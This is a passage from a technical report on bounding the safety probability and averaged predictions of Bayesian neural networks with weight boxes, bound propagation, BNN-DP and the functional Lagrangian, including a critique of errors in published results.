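The first two regions are boxes with infinite sides, though the algorithm builds only finite boxes. A weight that may take any value contributes a factor of 1 to the probability. The output is at most 1 × 1 in the third region and at most 0.5 × 2 in the last two, so these three regions are safe.

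IBP's bounds are exact here because each weight appears only once in the network. The whole shortfall of 0.029 comes from the area under the curve w₂ = 1/w₁ that the rectangles leave uncovered. Further boxes add less and less probability. Adding four more, (0, 0.25] × (2, 4], (0.5, 2/3] × (1, 1.5] and their mirror images, raises the total only to 0.933.

In this example, smaller and smaller boxes would bring the total as close to 0.948 as one likes. But Wicker and colleagues point out that, in general, their bounds need not converge to the true value as N increases, because bound propagation overestimates the range of outputs. Using boxes of a fixed size also limits the total, since no box that crosses the edge of H can pass the test.

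The set T may also consist of several boxes, as it did for two of the collision-avoidance specifications in 2020. Wicker and colleagues computed a lower bound for each piece and combined them with the union bound, by which the probability of failing somewhere is at most the sum of the probabilities of failing on each piece. Three lower bounds of 0.99 give 0.97 for all of T. One could instead keep only the weight boxes that pass on every piece. With the same weight boxes for each piece, this method never gives a lower result, because it subtracts a box's probability only once even if the box fails on several pieces.

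### When boxes overlap

Random draws from a concentrated distribution tend to produce overlapping boxes, and adding up their probabilities then counts some weights more than once. Suppose that three draws for the two-weight network, again with γ = 1, are (−1, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0). Their boxes are

A = [−2, 0] × [−0.5, 1.5], B = [−1.5, 0.5] × [−1.5, 0.5], C = [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]

All three are safe. Their probabilities are 0.298, 0.390 and 0.466, which add up to 1.154, an impossible value for a probability.

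Inclusion–exclusion corrects the count. Let Σ₁ be the sum of the boxes' probabilities, Σ₂ the sum of the probabilities of all pairwise intersections, Σ₃ the same for all triples, and so on. The probability of the union of M boxes is

Σ₁ − Σ₂ + Σ₃ − … ± Σ_M

An intersection of boxes is either empty or another box, so the error-function formula applies to every term. In the example, Σ₂ is 0.632 and Σ₃ is 0.131, so the union has probability 0.653.

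The full formula has 2ᴹ − 1 intersections, more than a million for only 20 boxes. The Bonferroni inequalities make it possible to stop early: the result is an upper bound on the union after an odd number of sums and a lower bound after an even number. A lower bound on P_safe therefore has to stop after an even number. Wicker and colleagues adopted this method in 2023. (Their printed formula has the signs reversed, and the text calls the intersections "disjoint unions".)

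Stopping after Σ₂ gives a sound lower bound of 0.523 in the example, but A and B alone have a union of 0.522, so adding C gains almost nothing. With more overlap the bound can become useless. For example, four copies of a box with probability p give 4p − 6p = −2p, which is negative. The number of pairs also grows quickly. The 2020 collision-avoidance experiments used up to 10,500 draws, which would give about 55 million pairs if the algorithm kept every box.

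Another option is to discard boxes until no two overlap. In the example every pair overlaps, so only one box can remain, and the best choice is C, with probability 0.466. Cutting the boxes into disjoint pieces would preserve the full probability of 0.653, but removing one box from another usually leaves a shape that is not a box. With n weights, covering that shape can take up to 2n boxes.

Replacing overlapping boxes with their hull, the smallest box that contains them all, can make the lower bound invalid. The boxes (0, 0.5] × (0, 2] and (0, 2] × (0, 0.5] are both safe, since the product of the two weights never exceeds 1 in either box. Their hull is (0, 2] × (0, 2], which contains the weight vector (2, 2) with an output of 4. The hull has probability 0.228. Adding this to the 0.75 from the other three quadrants gives 0.978, which is not a valid lower bound because the true P_safe is 0.948.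 Merging is safe only if the union is itself a box, for example when two boxes have the same interval for every weight but one and their intervals for that weight overlap or touch.

The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes. Wicker and colleagues say only that it goes through the safe boxes and merges them over each dimension in turn, so it is unclear whether it avoids this mistake. Their lower-bound theorem requires disjoint boxes that are all safe, so it holds only if the merging preserves safety.

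### Proving that a box is unsafe

A low lower bound is ambiguous. The network may really be unsafe, or the algorithm may have found too few boxes. The upper bound that Wicker and colleagues added in 2023 can tell these cases apart. For disjoint boxes in which every weight vector is unsafe, it is

P_safe ≤ 1 − Σ P(unsafe box)

A box counts as unsafe only if, for every w in the box, some x in T gives an output outside S. Failing the safety test does not prove this, because a box can fail when the enclosure is too loose or when the box contains both safe and unsafe weights. Finding one unsafe weight vector in the box is not enough either.

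To prove a box unsafe, the method looks for a single input that fails for every weight vector in the box. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since different weight vectors may fail on different inputs. The method draws w′ and builds a box as before, then runs a gradient-based attack on the network with weights w′ to find a candidate input x* in T. It then propagates the weight box through the network with the input fixed at x*, and counts the box as unsafe if the entire enclosure of the outputs lies outside S.

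The attack is used only to choose an input, and the proof comes from the enclosure, so a poor attack loosens the upper bound but does not invalidate it. Fixing the input also makes the enclosure tighter, because only the weights still range over intervals.

The final test must show that the enclosure and S have no point in common. One way to show this is to find a single constraint of S that every point of the enclosure violates. Showing only that the enclosure is not a subset of S is too weak. For example, if S is [−5, 5] and the enclosure is [−6, 6], both ends of the enclosure are unsafe and it is not a subset of S, but it contains every safe output. Wicker and colleagues describe the test in this weaker form in one passage, but the algorithm in their appendix has the correct condition.

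A check that relies on one input can miss boxes that are entirely unsafe. In the earlier example of networks that each fail on a different part of a circle, every network is unsafe, but no input makes all of them fail. Smaller boxes can help, because the networks in a small box tend to fail at similar inputs.

In the two-weight network T has only one input, so this problem does not arise. If both weights are greater than 1, their product is too, so this region is unsafe. It has probability 0.025. The region with w₁ in (0.5, 1] and w₂ > 2 is also unsafe, and it and its mirror image add 0.007. The upper bound is therefore about 0.968. The boxes in the table give a lower bound of 0.919, so P_safe lies in an interval of width 0.049. This width is the probability of the weight vectors that lie in neither the table's boxes nor these unsafe regions.

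## How tight the bounds are, and what breaks as networks grow

For the two-weight network, a few boxes are enough to bound P_safe to within an interval of width 0.049. A small network that classifies handwritten digits has 40,000 weights or more, and the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight.

### A product with one factor per weight

If q is a Gaussian with independent coordinates, the probability of a box that extends three standard deviations to either side of the mean for every weight falls exponentially with the number of weights. A single weight lies in its interval with probability 0.9973, but all 1,000 weights of a very small network do so with probability 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.067. Batten and colleagues use this example and give the figure as under 0.08.

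A wider box solves this problem, and it does not have to be much wider:

| Number of weights | Probability of a ±3 box | Half-width needed for a probability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 1.64 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 3.88 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 4.41 |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁸ | 4.88 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻¹¹⁷⁴ | 5.32 |

Going from a thousand weights to a million requires a box only 37% wider to keep the same probability. But the probability rises sharply with the box's width. With 100,000 weights, it is 0.002 for a box of ±4 standard deviations, 0.51 for ±4.5, and 0.94 for ±5. The bound is therefore good if a method can prove the ±5 box safe, but close to zero if it can't get past ±4.

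Using more boxes hardly helps. The box centred on the mean has the highest probability of any box its size, so with 10,000 weights and boxes extending ±3 standard deviations, it would take at least 275 billion boxes to reach a total probability of 0.5. Boxes centred on random draws have even less probability, because a draw is away from the mean in nearly every coordinate. With 1,000 weights, a ±3 box around a draw has an average probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 0.067 for the box around the mean.

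Researchers disagree about how bad this is. Wicker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, for a given error, the number of draws must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. Batten and colleagues say that exponentially many boxes are needed. The arithmetic above supports Batten and colleagues for boxes whose size is a fixed number of standard deviations.

The method therefore needs at least one very wide box, and the hard part is proving it safe. For example, a neuron might compute a weighted sum of 784 inputs, all equal to 1, with weights that have a standard deviation of 0.01. Across random draws of the weights, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.28, so it will practically never move by more than 2. However, a box of ±5.3 standard deviations includes the corner where all 784 weights are at their upper ends, which raises the sum by about 42. Hardly any draw comes close to that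 corner, but the proof has to cover the whole box. A better verifier cannot shrink the range for this neuron, because the range is already exact, but it can tighten the bounds in later layers.

### The results reported in 2020

Wicker and colleagues tested their method first on the regression network for y = x³ and then on vertical collision avoidance for aircraft. The collision avoidance network took four numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft and scored nine possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It had one hidden layer of 512 neurons, about 7,200 weights in total, and its test accuracy was 91%. Two of the four specifications required one particular advisory to score highest throughout a region of encounters, and the other two required that advisory never to score highest in a region.

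| Specification | Draws | Bound with IBP | Time | Bound with LBP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises descending | 10,500 | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
| Always advises climbing | 9,000 | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| Never advises descending | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| Never advises climbing | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

Wicker and colleagues then tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. A sampled network counted as safe if, under every permitted change to an image, it chose the class that the averaged prediction gives for the unchanged image. Each pixel could change by up to ε = 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer and ε = 0.001 for networks with two. With two hidden layers of 256 neurons, more than half of 100 test images had a reported bound above 0.9. With two layers of 512,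 the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. They concluded that the method gives useful bounds even for networks with over a million weights.

### An error in the code

Batten and colleagues ran the published code and found that it does not compute the formula in the paper. The formula multiplies the interval probabilities within each box, then adds the results across boxes. For each weight, the code instead merges the intervals from all the safe boxes and computes the probability of the merged set, then multiplies these probabilities across the weights.

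For example, suppose that two weights are both standard normal, and that the boxes (0, 1] × (0, 1] and (1, 2] × (1, 2] are safe for some specification. Their probabilities are 0.117 and 0.018, which add up to 0.135. The code would instead find that each weight lies in (0, 2] with probability 0.477, and square this to get 0.228. That is the probability of the whole square (0, 2] × (0, 2], which also includes (0, 1] × (1, 2] and (1, 2] × (0, 1]. These two boxes make up half the square's area, and nobody has proved them safe.

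The printed algorithm doesn't make clear whether merging overlapping boxes preserves safety. The merging in the code does not, and the error can grow enormously with the number of weights. For example, a network with 1,000 weights might have two safe boxes, one with every weight between 0 and 3 standard deviations above its mean and the other with every weight between 0 and 3 below. Together the boxes have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰². Merging the two intervals for each weight and multiplying the resulting probabilities gives 0.067, because this also counts every mixture of high and low weights.

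Batten and colleagues describe the values published in 2020 as large overestimates, but stress that the method itself is correct. To confirm the error, they asked two machine learning experts to check the code without suggesting that it might contain a mistake, and both found the same one. The published values had closely matched estimates from 500 sampled networks. Such a match normally indicates that a lower bound is tight, but here the supposed bound was too high.

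Batten and colleagues recomputed only results for image classifiers, so the collision-avoidance figures in the table above still come from the faulty code and should not count as established bounds. The figures could be correct, because a box of about ±5.7 standard deviations around the mean would have a probability of 0.9999 in a network of that size. But the published results do not show whether the algorithm ever proved such a box safe.

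Wicker and colleagues published the extended version of the work at the Formal Methods conference in 2024. They again give the correct formula, but their description of the method doesn't mention the error. They link to a different code repository from the one Batten and colleagues examined, so the criticism of the old code doesn't show whether the new code is right.

In the 2023 preprint, Wicker and colleagues studied horizontal collision avoidance with 40 small Bayesian networks and divided the entire input space into 1.8 million specifications. They reported a lower bound above 0.98 for 74% of these and an upper bound below 0.05 for about 21%. The computation took 61 hours on parallel hardware. They concluded that the system's 92% accuracy gave an incomplete picture, since roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust.

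The stated settings were five draws per specification and boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations. Each network had four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs, which makes 1,255 weights. One such box has a probability of at most 0.9876¹²⁵⁵, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so five boxes total less than one in a million. With the roughly 5,000 weights the preprint mentions, the probability would be smaller still. By the preprint's own formula, a lower bound of 0.98 is therefore impossible, and so is an upper bound of 0.05, because the unsafe boxes are the same size. The 2020 coding error does not seem to explain the discrepancy, as it would typically give about 0.1 with these settings. Either the settings or the calculation must have differed from the description.

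A regression task in the same preprint, predicting the strength of concrete, has the same problem. The preprint states that it used 10 boxes of ±2 standard deviations for a network with about 1,000 weights. These boxes have a total probability below 10⁻¹⁹, but the reported bounds are above 0.7.

### Growing each box until the proof fails

Besides correcting the code, Batten and colleagues changed how the algorithm chooses its boxes. The original method uses one box size for all images. A single size suits few images, because a box that is slightly too narrow contains almost no probability and one that is slightly too wide makes the proof fail.

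The first search, pure iterative expansion, starts with a small box that extends λ standard deviations on each side of a sampled weight vector. If LBP proves the box safe, the search tries 2λ, then 3λ, and continues until a proof fails. It keeps the last box that passed.

The second search, gradient-guided iterative expansion, computes how the safety margin at the original image changes with each weight. The margin is the amount by which the output satisfies the constraint. For each weight, the box extends further in the direction that raises the margin, and the longer side is 1 + ρ times as long as the shorter one, for a chosen ρ. If a weight has no effect on the margin near the drawn point, for example because it feeds an inactive ReLU, the search lengthens both sides.

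The two-weight network illustrates the difference. It is safe when its output is at most 1, so a box is safe if w₁w₂ never exceeds 1 where both weights are positive. Suppose that the draw is (0.5, 0.5) and λ = 0.25, and that the verifier's bounds are exact:

- A fixed box is [0.25, 0.75] × [0.25, 0.75], which has a probability of 0.031.
- Uniform expansion reaches [0, 1] × [0, 1] at its second step and fails at the third, where the output could be 1.25² = 1.56. The kept box has a probability of 0.117.
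- Increasing either weight lowers the margin, so with ρ = 1 the guided search extends twice as far downwards as upwards. Its second box, [−0.5, 1] × [−0.5, 1], is safe and has a probability of 0.284, and its third fails.

Given the same draws, uniform expansion always does at least as well as fixed boxes, because it starts with the same box. Batten and colleagues state that this also holds for the guided search, but that search starts with a larger box and can do worse. Suppose the draw is (−0.5, 2), with λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1. The fixed box [−1, 0] × [1.5, 2.5] is safe, because w₁ is never positive. Neither weight affects the output at the drawn point, so the guided search doubles every side and starts with [−1.5, 0.5] × [1, 3]. The output can reach 1.5 in that box, so the proof fails and the search keeps nothing. A small λ makes such failures less likely.

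Both searches still centre their boxes on random draws, although Batten and colleagues note that the mean is the best centre for a single box. With 100,000 weights, a box around the mean needs a half-width of 4.9 standard deviations to have a probability of 0.9, while boxes around random draws need about 6.9 to average the same probability.

### The corrected results

Each method in the comparison could make the same number of LBP calls per image. Batten and colleagues also tuned the size of the fixed boxes by grid search, because a poorly chosen size gave bounds close to zero. The last three columns of the table show the average lower bound on P_safe, in per cent. "2×256" means two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the weight counts follow from the layer sizes.

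| Network | Weights | Accuracy (%) | ε | Fixed boxes | Uniform expansion | Guided expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×128 | 102,000 | 96 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1×256 | 204,000 | 94 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| 1×512 | 407,000 | 94 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2×256 | 269,000 | 92 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2×512 | 670,000 | 82 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 2×1024 | 1,864,000 | 68 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
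| 2×50 (new) | 42,000 | 96 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| 2×150 (new) | 142,000 | 92 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10 network (new) | – | 72 | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

The first six networks come from the 2020 work. For the three with a single hidden layer, the new searches more than double the bound. With two hidden layers they add much less, probably because the proofs become looser with depth, which a better choice of boxes cannot fix. Only one of the MNIST networks has more than a million weights, and its bound is zero, so the 2020 claim about networks of that size no longer holds after the correction.

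The values of ε are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step of brightness in a digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004. With ε = 0.001, no pixel can change by a full step, so the only ordinary digital image in T is the original. The proof covers a box of real-valued inputs around that image, but not a visibly altered digit. Certified training of networks with fixed weights had already produced useful guarantees on the same digits at ε = 0.3 in 2018.

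In the last row ε is zero, so the image does not change and all the difficulty comes from the uncertain weights. The network classifies small colour photographs with 72% accuracy, and only its last three layers are Bayesian. The bound is still only 35.6%, which is the share of the probability that the method could prove safe on average.

Averages obscure the differences between individual images. For the 1×256 network, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9% or below 0.1%. This is expected in high dimensions, where slightly widening or narrowing a box adds or removes almost all its probability. The same effect appeared during expansion. The uniform search took eight steps to produce noticeable bounds on the MNIST networks and reached its best results by the thirteenth step at the latest.

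Gradient guidance matters most for images close to the threshold. With ρ = 0.2, it raised the bound for one colour photograph from 36.5% to 97.8%. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time.

### Posteriors that are almost points

Batten and colleagues noticed that the six older networks have narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.00001 per weight, which changes what a bound on P_safe means.

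Rounding a weight of 0.1 to a standard 16-bit floating-point number changes it by 0.000024, more than two of these standard deviations. Even moving every weight by up to 5 standard deviations changes the sum at a first-layer neuron by at most 0.04, and by that much only if every pixel is white. Nearly all the networks that q is likely to produce are therefore almost identical. Unless the network is already on the edge of the specification, either practically all of them are safe or practically none are. A bound of 0.999 then adds little to an ordinary proof for the single network at the mean of q.

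The data probably don't justify such certainty either. In the one-weight model from the start of this report, with a prior standard deviation of 1, it would take about ten billion observations at x = 1 to reduce the posterior's standard deviation to 0.00001, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images. The comparison is loose because a network's weights don't behave like that single weight, but it suggests that the narrowness comes more from the training settings than from the evidence. A certificate for such a narrow q is valid, but it doesn't show that the network is safe across the full range of weights that are plausible given the data.

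The two new MNIST networks, 2×50 and 2×150, are a better test because their weights vary more. Batten and colleagues trained them to have standard deviations of about 0.001, a hundred times larger than in the older networks, with similar accuracy. A box of ±5 standard deviations can therefore change a first-layer sum by up to 4, compared with 0.04 before. The guided search still reached average bounds of 71.8% and 56.4%, although these networks are much smaller than the largest older ones. They also withstood attacks better, keeping accuracies of 70% and 54% at ε = 0.05, compared with 42% or less for the six older networks.

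The number of weights alone is a poor measure of scale, because a method that works with 670,000 nearly fixed weights may not work with 670,000 uncertain ones.

### The remaining gap

The bounds can be low because the proofs are weak or because the networks are unsafe. To estimate how much weak proofs contribute, Batten and colleagues sampled 50 networks per image and used IBP to check each one with its weights fixed. For most of the Bayesian networks in the table, the share of samples that passed was higher than the bound from any of the three methods. With 50 samples, the estimate for a single image can be off by up to 0.19 at 95% confidence, though averaging over many images reduces the error. IBP also fails to certify some safe networks, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

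Batten and colleagues give two reasons why the gap should grow with network size. As the number of weights increases, the bound depends more on a single large box, which makes a tight proof for that box more important. Bound propagation also gets looser in larger networks. They suggest replacing it with a tighter verification method, which would help with both problems.

Splitting the undecided region is another way to close the gap, and works well in few dimensions. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a network with fixed weights and Gaussian inputs. They add up the probabilities of safe boxes with the same error-function formula, but the boxes contain inputs instead of weights. Their algorithm repeatedly takes the most probable undecided box and samples points in it, favouring those whose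 outputs are close to the edge of the safe set. It then fits a regression tree to these points to decide where to cut. They prove that the gap between the upper and lower bounds eventually falls below any chosen threshold. Their benchmarks include collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs. In the 2×50 network, halving every weight's interval once would produce about 2⁴²⁰⁰⁰ pieces, so the same strategy would have to leave nearly all the weights unsplit.

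Verification still handles far smaller networks when the weights are uncertain than when they are fixed. Tools in the 2026 verification competition handled a classifier with 138 million weights, while the largest network with a bound above zero in the corrected table has 670,000 weights, and its posterior is concentrated almost at a single point. In 2024 Wicker and colleagues reported useful guarantees for Bayesian networks with four hidden layers and images with more than 16,000 input values. This extends the range of architectures, but handling a larger image or a deeper network does not by itself make the bounds tight.

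Training the network differently can also make the problem easier. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) does this by including worst-case perturbations in the training objective. Some methods avoid boxes of weights altogether. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patane and colleagues) propagates bounds through the network's intermediate values and reports bounds up to four orders of magnitude tighter than earlier methods. However, these bounds apply to the prediction averaged over the posterior, not to P_safe.

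## Guarantees for the averaged prediction

P_safe concerns single networks drawn from q. Many users of a Bayesian network never act on a single network's output, because they average over many, and they need to know whether the averaged answer stays safe. Wicker and colleagues call this property decision robustness. If ŷ(x) is the final answer at the input x, it requires

ŷ(x) ∈ S for every x in T

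This is either true or false, whereas P_safe is a number between 0 and 1.

The final prediction is usually the mean output, E_q[f(x; w)], in regression, and the class with the highest mean probability, E_q[p_c(x; w)], in classification, where p_c is the softmax probability of class c. These predictions are best if the regression loss is the squared error and all misclassifications are equally bad. If some misclassifications are worse than others, the classification threshold changes. For example, if wrongly telling patients that they are healthy is nine times as bad as wrongly telling them that they are ill, the prediction should be "healthy" only when the mean probability of that class exceeds 0.9.

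### Neither guarantee implies the other

Suppose that, for a single input with two possible classes, 60% of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.51 and the rest give it 0. P_safe is 0.6, but the average probability is 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.306, so the averaged decision is wrong. If instead 40% of the networks give the right class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0.49, P_safe is 0.4, but the average is 0.694, so the averaged decision is right.

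A higher P_safe does not remove the problem. If 99% of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.501 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.496 and the averaged prediction is still wrong. A margin helps because, by the earlier bound, the average probability is at least a · P_safe. If S requires the right class to have a probability of at least 0.9 and P_safe is 0.6, the average is at least 0.54, which is enough for a correct decision.

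Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) argue in *Make Sure You're Unsure* for verifying the averaged prediction because that is how people use Bayesian networks in practice. They also describe this requirement as less restrictive than P_safe. This is true of the formula they give, pointwise safety, which is never smaller than P_safe. But their experiments concern average class probabilities, and the first example above shows that the average can be wrong even when most networks are safe.

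Averaging does not by itself make a network robust. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that even fairly simple attacks work well against Bayesian networks, including those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers' arguments that these networks are inherently robust.

### Bounding the average with boxes

The weight boxes used for P_safe can also bound an average. Take disjoint boxes J₁, J₂, and so on. For each box, bound propagation gives a number mᵢ such that p_c(x; w) is at least mᵢ for every x in T and every w in Jᵢ. The box therefore contributes at least P(Jᵢ) · mᵢ to the average. Outside the boxes, the only certainty is that a probability is never negative, so

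E_q[p_c(x; w)] ≥ Σ P(Jᵢ) mᵢ + 0 · (1 − Σ P(Jᵢ)) for every x in T

The upper bound uses the largest value in each box and assigns 1, instead of 0, to the weights outside the boxes. If the boxes cover 0.9 of the posterior probability and the class probability is at least 0.8 in all of them, the average is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the class probability is also at most 0.95 in all of them, the average is at most 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955.

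These boxes don't have to be safe, so the method never discards one. But they have to cover a lot of probability. With two classes, certifying a correct decision requires a lower bound above 0.5, so the boxes must cover more than half of q's probability. In a large network, this again requires at least one very wide box.

Wicker and colleagues state that the bound carries over to regression if the output replaces the class probability. This works only if the output has a smallest and a largest possible value. An ordinary regression output has neither, and a Gaussian q always leaves some probability outside a finite number of finite boxes, so the term for this uncovered probability is infinite. Their appendix covers a case without this problem, in which the penalty for an error is proportional to its size. The best prediction is then the median, which does not depend on how extreme the uncovered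 outputs are. For example, if boxes with more than half the probability all give outputs of at least 3, the median is also at least 3.

The bound is also pessimistic because each box can have its own worst input, while a real attacker has to choose one input for all the networks. In the earlier circle example, each network fails on its own interval of length 0.01. Suppose each network gives the right class probability 0 there and 1 elsewhere. The average is 0.99 at every input, but each network's minimum is 0, so the lower bound is 0 even with infinitely small boxes and a perfect verifier.

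Splitting T into short arcs solves this. On an arc of length 0.1, only 11% of the networks fail anywhere, so the lower bound is 0.89. Ten such arcs cover the circle, and the bound holds on all of them. Combining the arcs does not require a union bound, as it would for P_safe, because decision robustness concerns the average at one input at a time.

### Proving that a network stays unsure

Upper bounds are useful when no class is correct. For example, a traffic-sign classifier should have low confidence in every class when shown a meaningless sign. S then contains the outputs in which no class probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If the upper bound for every class is below the threshold, no perturbation in T can make the averaged prediction confident in any class.

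In 2023 Wicker and colleagues tested this on two German traffic signs, "construction ahead" and the 50 km/h speed limit. They trained a convolutional network with 471,000 weights and let each pixel value change by up to 2/255. They reported certifying 53.8% of 250 test images as correctly classified. With a threshold of 0.55, they also reported certifying that the network's predictions were uncertain for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs, and nine of ten international signs.

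The network was a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 72%. Ordinary training reached 98%, but nothing could then be certified for any of the tested images, so the network was trained with a method that promotes robustness. The figure of 53.8% is not impressive compared with a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is perfectly robust and is right half the time if the two classes are equally common.

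The stated settings also cannot produce these certificates. With two classes, the two upper bounds add up to at least 1 plus the uncovered probability, so both can be below 0.55 only if the boxes cover more than 90% of q. The preprint describes three boxes of ±3 standard deviations, which in a network of this size have a total probability below 10⁻⁵⁵⁰. As with the horizontal collision-avoidance results, either the settings or the calculation must have differed from the description. The same is true of the results for a digit classifier in the preprint, whose confidence on pictures of clothing reportedly stayed below 0.4 for ε up to 0.06.

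Networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo don't have this difficulty, because each box is a single point and together the boxes cover all the sampled weights. For collision avoidance, the gap between their upper and lower bounds averaged 0.11 but was as large as 0.72 for some inputs.

### Functions in place of Lagrange multipliers

The box method assumes the worst weights in each box, even though extreme values would mostly cancel out in an average. Berrada and colleagues take the average into account layer by layer. Let h be the random values of a hidden layer and y the random output. They bound E[c(y)], where c(y) is the probability of a wrong class minus that of the right one. If this average is negative throughout T for every wrong class, the decision is robust.

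Lagrange multipliers are a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. They turn each constraint into a penalty, usually a number times the amount of the violation. Here the constraint is that each layer's distribution must follow from the previous one, so Berrada and colleagues use a whole function for each layer. They call the method the functional Lagrangian. With one hidden layer and any two functions λ₁ and λ₂,

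E[c(y)] = E[c(y) − λ₂(y)] + E[λ₂(y) − λ₁(h)] + E[λ₁(h)]

because the added terms cancel. Replacing each part by its largest possible value gives

E[c(y)] ≤ max_y [c(y) − λ₂(y)] + max_h [E[λ₂(y) | h] − λ₁(h)] + max_x E[λ₁(h) | x]

with x in T. Each maximum involves only one layer's values, so the problem splits into smaller ones. The bound is sound for any choice of functions. It is exact when λ₂ = c and λ₁(h) = E[c(y) | h], since the first two terms are then zero. Computing those functions is as hard as the original problem, so for Bayesian networks the method uses linear functions and improves their coefficients by gradient descent.

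A single random number shows the benefit. Let z follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, restricted to the interval [0, 1], and suppose that one wants an upper bound on the average of e^(−z). The worst value of z gives a bound of 1. The restricted variable has a mean of 0.54, and the best linear function uses this to give 0.66. The exact average is 0.61. (Berrada and colleagues print a bound of 0.37 for an equivalent example, which is too low because they use a mean of 1.)

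With linear functions, these maxima are generally finite only if each layer's values are bounded, which a Gaussian q does not ensure. Berrada and colleagues therefore truncate each weight's Gaussian at three standard deviations. They also assume that the weights of different layers are independent. Their method certified more images than LBP on all six MNIST networks from 2020. The share of images certified rose from 60.2% to 74.6% for the network with one layer of 512 neurons, and from 39.4% to 42.4% for the largest two-layer network. The computation took about 30 times as long.

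They also bounded how well a network's confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones under attack, measured as the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. For a digit classifier at ε = 0.01, they raised the guaranteed value from 55.4% to 65.0%. For a large network on colour photographs, they raised it from 0% to 29.5%, which is still below the 50% that random guessing achieves.

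Adams and colleagues object that the cut-off removes most of the posterior. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, only 0.1% of q remains. The objection is valid if the result is called a guarantee for the original q, but users can easily avoid the problem by sampling from the cut-off distribution, redrawing any weight that falls outside its limits. The guarantee then applies to the distribution they use, and each weight's standard deviation is only about 1% smaller than under q.

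### Averaging one layer at a time

BNN-DP, the method of Adams and colleagues, needs no cut-off. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages and reuses each stage's result in the next. It starts at the output and works backwards. V_K(z) is the average final output when the last hidden layer has the values z. Each earlier function then averages over the weights of one more layer:

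V_{k−1}(z) = E[V_k(z′)]

where z′ is the random result of passing z through the next layer. At the end of the recursion, V₀(x) is exactly the averaged prediction at x. These are essentially the same functions that would make the functional Lagrangian exact. BNN-DP cannot compute them exactly either, but it encloses each one between pieces of linear functions.

The improvement comes from how it treats the weights. For fixed z, a neuron's weighted sum is Gaussian, with some mean m and standard deviation s. The average output of its ReLU then has an exact formula:

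E[ReLU] = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

For the neuron with 784 inputs in the previous section, the sum had a standard deviation of 0.28, but a box proof had to allow for a change of 42. If the sum has mean 0, this formula gives an average output of 0.11.

A single linear function cannot stay close to a curve over the infinite range of a Gaussian. BNN-DP therefore divides each hidden layer's possible values into regions, one of which is unbounded but has low probability. Two regions per layer were enough in almost all the classification and regression experiments.

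The method as tested assumes a Gaussian q in which the weights of different neurons are independent, though weights entering the same neuron may be correlated. The table compares this method, which covers the whole Gaussian, with the functional Lagrangian, which was applied to a Gaussian cut off at three standard deviations. A narrower certified interval is better in the regression task, which predicts the movement of a robot arm, and a larger certified ε is better in the image tasks.

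| Task | Hidden layers | Measure | BNN-DP | Functional Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 1×64 | Interval width | 0.044 | 0.3 |
| Robot arm | 2×256 | Interval width | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| Robot arm | 3×256 | Interval width | 69.5 | 21.9 million |
| Handwritten digits | 1×64 | Certified ε | 0.0150 | 0.0102 |
| Handwritten digits | 3×64 | Certified ε | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Clothing | 1 convolutional, 1×64 | Certified ε | 0.00065 | 0.00122 |

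BNN-DP gives far tighter intervals in regression, although a width of 69.5 is probably still too wide to be useful. The functional Lagrangian certified a larger ε for the convolutional networks, but only for the cut-off distribution, and it took roughly a hundred times as much computing time.

Batten and colleagues later tightened the bounds on P_safe, but not those on the average. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and Lahijanian, 2024) approximates the entire output distribution of a network with random weights, with a proven limit on the error. This gives more information than a bound on the mean, but the error limit applies at a finite set of inputs, so it does not by itself cover every x in T.

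### Matching the guarantee to the use

P_safe is relevant to a company that draws one network and keeps it, pointwise safety to one that draws a new network for each query, and decision robustness to one that draws many networks and averages their predictions. Wicker and colleagues recommend bounds on the average for checking correctness and confidence, and bounds on P_safe for checking whether the networks disagree about an unfamiliar input. The average doesn't reveal disagreement, because a probability of 0.5 can come either from networks that are all unsure or from two equal groups that are each certain of a different class.

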